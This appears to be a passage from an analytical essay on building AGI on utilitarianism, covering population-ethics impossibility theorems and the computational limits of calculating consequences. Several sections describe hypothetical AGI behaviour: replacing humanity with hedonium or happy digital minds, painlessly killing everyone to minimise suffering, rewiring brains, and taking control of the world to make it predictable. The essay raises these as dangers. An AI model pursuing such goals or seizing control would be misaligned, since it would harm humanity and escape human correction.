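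The theorem's other conditions are egalitarian dominance, which is the same as before, two limits on how far one person's slight loss can outweigh large gains to many others, and weak non-sadism. Weak non-sadism requires that adding enough sufficiently bad lives is never better than adding any number of good ones. The critical-level view fails this condition. With a critical level of 50, adding a million people at welfare 1 lowers the total by 49 million points, while adding 40,000 people at −1,000 lowers it by only 42 million, so the AGI would create the 40,000 people in misery instead.

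Attempts to get round such results continue, for example in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025). Spears and Budolfson argue instead, in *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), that the Repugnant Conclusion cannot help anyone choose between theories. They define it more broadly than usual and prove that any plausible ordering implies some instance of it.

A programmer still has to choose how to treat population size, which is only one of the "free variables" that Shulman and colleagues find in consequentialism. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, hedonists disagree over how much each state between pleasure and pain is worth, and preference utilitarians disagree over what a preference is and whether satisfying it counts if the person never finds out. All of them also need a way to compare and combine the welfare of different individuals, such as summing or averaging.

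Shulman and colleagues think the choice between utilitarian views matters for machines, even though human utilitarians who disagree on these points mostly behave alike. People's moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and the theory they profess mostly rationalises those decisions afterwards, so a total utilitarian and an average utilitarian can both treat people decently. A machine with the theory but none of the intuitions would act on the difference. In the worked example, the total and average views differ on whether a million drab minds are better than humanity.

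### Minimising suffering instead

Negative utilitarians avoid some of the trouble because they try to minimise suffering and give no weight, or much less, to producing happiness. Knutsson, who holds a suffering-focused view, points out that most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making some happy people happier can make up for somebody else's negative welfare. Knutsson thinks such a trade would be immoral and regards the theorems as "non-issues". Ajantaival (2022) argues that views on which nothing offsets suffering avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

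For an AGI, however, the goal of minimising suffering would be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that a machine with the final goal of minimising human suffering would find a way to kill all humans painlessly, since without humans there is no human suffering. In the worked example, this goal ranks an empty universe above A if even one of the 1,000 people ever has a headache, and level with C if the ecstatic minds never suffer.

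### Accepting the outcome

A convinced hedonist can see humanity's replacement as a great improvement. Häggström discusses a passage in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that takes this possibility seriously. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is the objectively true morality. If any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover this and act on it, then building one dooms humanity, because human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. If the machine instead keeps whatever goals its designers give it, the designers have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

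Bostrom suggests turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and keeping a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would remain for hedonium, so the preserve would reduce the total pleasure by about one part in a hundred billion. Häggström calls the compromise "astonishing".

Leaving the Milky Way to humans and filling the other galaxies with happy minds would suit humans who care mainly about having a future very well. But a strict maximiser would fill the Milky Way too, so the designers would have to write the exception into its goals. They would also be risking everything outside the Milky Way on hedonism being true. If it is false, a hundred billion galaxies that might have held civilisations would hold something worth much less.

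### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion counts against a theory

In a joint statement by Zuber and colleagues, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Tännsjö, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agree that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They do not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism.

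Their reasons differ. Some of them think intuition is unreliable here because nobody can grasp such large numbers, or because people imagine themselves in the population and naturally prefer the pleasant one. Readers may also take a life "barely worth living" to be a bad life, when by definition it is good. In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online discussion of the statement, critics complained that it contained little argument and relied on the prestige of its signatories. Dean Spears, a signatory, replied that it takes a substantive position.

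The statement helps defend the total view against option B but not against option C, where everyone is ecstatic. One of its arguments also weakens once AGI is involved. Zuber and colleagues observe that the enormous population may never be feasible, so a theory that entails the Repugnant Conclusion might never recommend anything repugnant in practice. But an AGI that could make minds out of computer hardware would change what is feasible.

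In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from the same resources, partly because there could be so many of them. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn that the population of conscious systems could grow very rapidly if people have incentives to build them, since software is easy to copy. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2025) estimates that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, though the figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

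Those minds might not be happy. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% expected the balance to be negative. These forecasts concern minds that people are likely to build, whereas a utilitarian AGI would design minds to be happy. It would still need to know which systems have welfare and where one individual ends and the next begins. Shiller lists both among the obstacles to measuring digital minds' welfare, and notes that some of these minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences.

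Copying also raises the question of whether the millionth identical mind is worth as much as the first. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposed ethics for humans and AI, discounts redundant lives. If a society of $N$ flourishing members adds $M$ barely happy strangers with no distinctive ties to it, the added value depends on the fraction $M/(N+M)$, which never exceeds 1. For a society of 1,000, a million strangers bring the fraction to about 0.999, so going from a million to a billion adds almost nothing.

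This rules out the drab population, and identical minds in identical loops should also score poorly. An AGI might respond by making each mind slightly different, so a lot depends on how one measures redundancy. The calculation is also made from the standpoint of the existing community, which already gives existing people a special status.

### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to pick one of the unwelcome conclusions and program it in while there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus. He proposes giving up the complete ranking instead. The machine could use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities, such as 70% that one outcome is better than the other.

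With a partial order, at least two of the comparisons in the circle have to be uncertain, because if the three steps from 1,000 people at 100 to 1,001,000 people at 3 are all definite, they determine how the first population compares with the last. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so if the machine instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, its probabilities that each condition fails must add up to at least 100%.

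Eckersley admits that it is hard to know what the machine should do when no option is clearly best. It could do nothing, ask a human, pick at random, keep looking for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie. Asking a human seems much safer than picking at random when one of the options is to replace humanity.

Uncertainty would make an AGI hesitate to choose C only if it extended to hedonism or to whether existing people have special claims. An AGI that was unsure only whether to use the total view, the average view or a critical level of 50 would still choose C, because all three rank it first.

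### Other theories have the same problem

Arrhenius's theorems apply to any ranking of populations by welfare, not just utilitarian ones. Eckersley argues that they already affect far more ordinary decisions than filling the universe with happy minds. A system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, for example, makes trade-offs between the length, quality and number of lives, whether or not anyone intended it to.

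Value learning, which Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer, does not avoid the problem either. Eckersley points out that if the machine learns a complete ranking from people's choices, the ranking has to violate some of the same intuitions, because the choices conflict. Some value learning methods pool the preferences of people who exist now and may give the machine a person-affecting view that nobody chose.

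So population ethics is unsettled, which is a reason for caution about any AGI that ranks whole futures. Classical utilitarianism is more dangerous than most theories because it requires the AGI to bring about the top-ranked population and doesn't protect the present one. An AGI with a firm rule against killing people could reject options B and C without settling population ethics, though it would still have to decide how many new minds to make with the resources people weren't using.

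## Whether a machine could compute the consequences

Before rewiring people or replacing them with happier minds, a utilitarian AGI would have to determine that this would produce the most pleasure. Allen, Varner and Zinser doubted in 2000 that any machine could calculate this. Their doubt counts against building a utilitarian AGI only if a powerful machine acting on a wrong answer could do great harm. Otherwise, the machine might miss the best action and still do a lot of good.

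### Wallach's three problems

Sotala and Yampolskiy report three problems that Wallach found in top-down approaches. First, the effects of an action "cascade in never-ending interactions", so the machine has to know which effects to count and when to stop. Second, the machine faces the frame problem, which is to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones without examining them all, even though any fact might matter. For example, a robot about to open a window should notice the baby asleep beside it and ignore the pattern on the curtains. Third, the machine has to gather background information and keep it up to date.

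Wallach illustrates the cascade with a utilitarian calculation, but the problems apply to top-down approaches in general. A robot with a Kantian rule against deceiving people also has to work out which facts are relevant to what they believe. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that robots also need to infer people's beliefs and intentions, because someone who orders a robot to do wrong has good reason to lie to it.

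### Moral arithmetic on a small scale

The calculation itself can be very easy. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, their program for hedonistic act utilitarianism. In the Andersons' full formula, the value of an action is

$$\sum_{\text{people affected}} \text{intensity}\times\text{duration}\times\text{probability}$$

where displeasure has a negative intensity. JEREMY simplifies this by leaving out duration. The user types in each possible action and the name of each person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure, which the program scores from 2 to −2, and one of three likelihoods, which it scores as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

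Suppose a user is choosing between visiting a lonely aunt and going to a concert with a friend:

| Action | Aunt | User | Friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the aunt | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Go to the concert | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.6 |

JEREMY would recommend the concert. The user has done all the difficult work of thinking of the actions, listing the people and guessing how each would feel. JEREMY leaves out anyone the user forgets, and a spoiled evening can get the same score as a spoiled life, −2.

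Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same data. They think the theory can be made practical, but reject it because it could permit killing one person to save five.

An AGI would have to supply its own data and look more than one evening ahead. If it can take 10 actions at each step, and each action has 3 possible outcomes, every step multiplies the number of branches by 30. There are 900 branches after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten. A computer that examined a billion branches per second would need about a week for ten steps and 450,000 years for fifteen.

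Those figures apply to a machine that evaluates every branch separately. Many branches lead to the same situation, and a machine that recognises this can evaluate each situation once. In a world with a million possible situations, ten steps would then take about 300 million evaluations instead of 590 trillion. But twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to produce a million situations, and a hundred produce about $10^{30}$.

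People who say that nobody can compute the consequences may mean that no program could ever finish the calculation, that it could take impossibly long, or that the necessary facts can't be obtained. These three claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

### Incomputable in principle

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, gives a version of utilitarianism that no computer could run. It applies to cellular automata, simple artificial worlds made of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in such a world is labelled as an agent, so the theory has to find the agents as well as add up their welfare. Oesterheld treats every finite pattern of cells as a candidate. For each pattern and each possible utility function, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that maximising that function is the pattern's goal. This probability is higher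 if something with that goal would have been likely to choose the pattern. The value of a whole history $h$ is then

$$\sum_i\sum_s\sum_u P(u\mid s,i)\,u(h)$$

where $i$ is a time step, $s$ is a pattern that exists at that step and $u$ is a utility function.

The sum in Oesterheld's formula runs over all time steps, patterns and utility functions, and it may not converge. Oesterheld suggests weighting the utility functions by Solomonoff's prior, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. No program can compute that prior exactly, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs eventually stop. Applying the formula to the real world would also require information about every particle.

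Oesterheld's formula is incomputable because it is meant to leave nothing for the programmer to decide. JEREMY avoids the problem by asking the user who is affected. An AGI's designers could likewise specify in advance which beings count and how to measure their welfare, though they might get it wrong. So Oesterheld's result doesn't show that utilitarianism itself is incomputable. But it does make oversight a problem, because, as Oesterheld points out, people can't easily check an incomputable formula for flaws, such as the possibility that trivial agents with trivial preferences dominate the total.

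Stenseke (2023) writes in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that finding the best policy for an agent that sees only part of its world and plans over an unlimited future is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. An agent that gives later rewards less weight can stop looking ahead once the remainder is too small to matter. Utilitarians usually give future happiness the same weight as present happiness, so an agent built on their view has no such stopping point. If the future is finite, the problem becomes decidable but is still generally intractable.

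### Intractable in the worst case

Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Stenseke first assumes that the machine has an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any plan. Choosing the best of $n$ single actions then takes only $n$ queries. But a plan can combine several actions, and a combination may be much better or worse than its parts. With four actions there are 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. With twenty there are about a million, or more than six quintillion if order matters. The machine has to query the oracle about all of them only if their values follow no pattern it could exploit.

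Real machines have no oracle and must infer what their actions will cause. One common tool for this is the Bayesian network, which Cloos planned to use in the household robot. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Stenseke assumes, as most computer scientists do, that no tractable method exists for such problems.

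Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, ask whether a finished plan is permissible. Under their utilitarian principle, the plan must end in a state at least as good as any other the agent could have reached. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. For example, a plan might earn one point when the agent could earn a second by reaching some difficult goal. The plan is permissible only if that goal is unreachable, so checking the plan can be as hard as finding out whether any plan would reach the goal.

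Their deontological principle is much easier to check, because the machine only has to search the plan for actions labelled as bad, though somebody has to supply the labels. A rule based on Asimov's first law, which forbids any harm that another plan would have avoided, is PSPACE-complete too. The difficulty therefore seems to come from comparing a plan with all its alternatives, which theories other than utilitarianism may also require. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes and found hedonism easier than either, so how hard a theory looks depends a good deal on how it is formalised.

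### Unknowable in advance

Unlimited computing power would not help a machine that lacked the facts. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Nobody at the time could have known that Adolf Hitler would be one of her distant descendants. Almost anything people do may affect who meets whom and which children are born, and those effects may eventually far outweigh the intended ones.

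A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Sparing the woman was as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one, so the bandit should go by the foreseeable effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this for simple cases but not for cases of "complex cluelessness", in which there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives changes the size of later populations, which might be good or bad for the people in them.

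An AGI would know more than people do, but it might not be able to predict much further ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days. But a very powerful AGI could make the future easier to predict by controlling it. A universe full of identical happy minds would be much easier to forecast than a human civilisation. Cluelessness may therefore give a utilitarian AGI one more reason to take control.

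### What an AGI would have to solve anyway

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply to Wallach that these problems may partly reflect the lack of machines with good general learning abilities. Building an AGI would require solving the frame problem anyway, so they may be less challenging than they seem. A machine that couldn't tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones would be as bad at running a factory as at maximising happiness, so its ethics would not be a concern.

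Progress since the survey supports this reply. Large language models have learned a great deal of background information, can look up much of what they lack, and can usually pick out the facts that matter in an ordinary situation. When they plan, they can consider a few promising actions instead of searching every possible sequence of actions. JEREMY's user could now ask a model to list the possible actions, the people affected and their likely feelings, and would often get a sensible answer.

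The reply is weaker against the objection that effects cascade. Better learning makes predictions more accurate, but it doesn't settle how far into the future a utilitarian machine should look, or whose welfare it should include. The machine could treat further thinking as an action and stop when the expected benefit no longer justified the delay. But estimating that benefit also takes thought, so in practice somebody has to set a limit on how long it thinks.

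### Settling for a good answer

Worst-case results provide little information about typical cases. Stenseke introduces complexity with the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where tasting every combination at one per second would take 34 years, but people make decent salads in a few minutes.

Bayesian networks are also much easier to handle when they have a simple structure. If each event depends only on the one before, a machine can calculate probabilities quickly, however long the chain is. Stenseke warns that the real world may not have such a simple structure, and that a simplified network may get the causes wrong. Some problems are hard even to approximate, such as dividing a few babysitters' attention among a larger number of children, each of whom may get into mischief while nobody is watching.

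Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is a weak objection to building AGI on utilitarianism, because humans can't be morally perfect either. An AGI could be very successful without being perfect, for example if it always picked the third-best of a billion plans.

A more serious worry is that a machine searching for the highest score tends to choose a plan it has overestimated. Suppose an AGI compares 1,000 plans that are all worth nothing, and its estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 32, or about 49 if the AGI compares a million plans. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If one of the plans is a disaster that the machine has badly overestimated, a wider search makes the machine more likely to find and choose it. An AGI with control over the world's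 resources might make a mistake that nobody could reverse, whereas JEREMY's mistakes could spoil an evening.

An AGI that approximates consequences instead of calculating them exactly is no less likely to rewire human brains, because it only needs a confident estimate that doing so would produce more pleasure than the alternatives.

### A standard without a method

Cloos's distinction between a standard of rightness and a method of deciding has a long history. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all offered their principle as a standard rather than a strict decision procedure. Oesterheld says the incomputable formula isn't meant as a decision procedure for humans. A person can be a good utilitarian by keeping promises and giving to effective charities without adding up anyone's pleasure.

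The distinction answers the charge that utilitarianism must be false because nobody can follow it. It is less help to a programmer, who has to give the machine some method of deciding. To show that one method is better than another by utilitarian standards, the programmer would have to compare all their consequences, which nobody can do. Trials could compare the methods over a few months or years, much as doctors test treatments, but would miss distant effects. Trial and error is also dangerous when some errors would be catastrophic.

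A cautious programmer might choose a method that forbids drastic actions and makes the AGI consult people when it is unsure. This could well be the best method by utilitarian standards, given how little anyone knows. But the safety would come from the restrictions, and utilitarianism would be only one possible reason for adopting them.

### Extrapolated volition is hard to compute too

Sotala and Yampolskiy also raise computational tractability as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AGI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. On one interpretation, the machine would have to model the values of everyone on Earth and how they would change as people talked to each other, became more intelligent and chose which values to keep. That looks at least as hard as predicting how much pleasure an action would cause.

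Sotala and Yampolskiy think that a hybrid approach, in which AGIs work with people to discover what they want, is more likely to avoid the computing problem. It would fail if an AGI took control before anyone had taught it the right values. But they still regard value learning as one of the most important areas to work on, and treat its computational difficulty as an open question rather than a reason to give up. A utilitarian could fairly ask that the difficulty of computing consequences be treated the same way.
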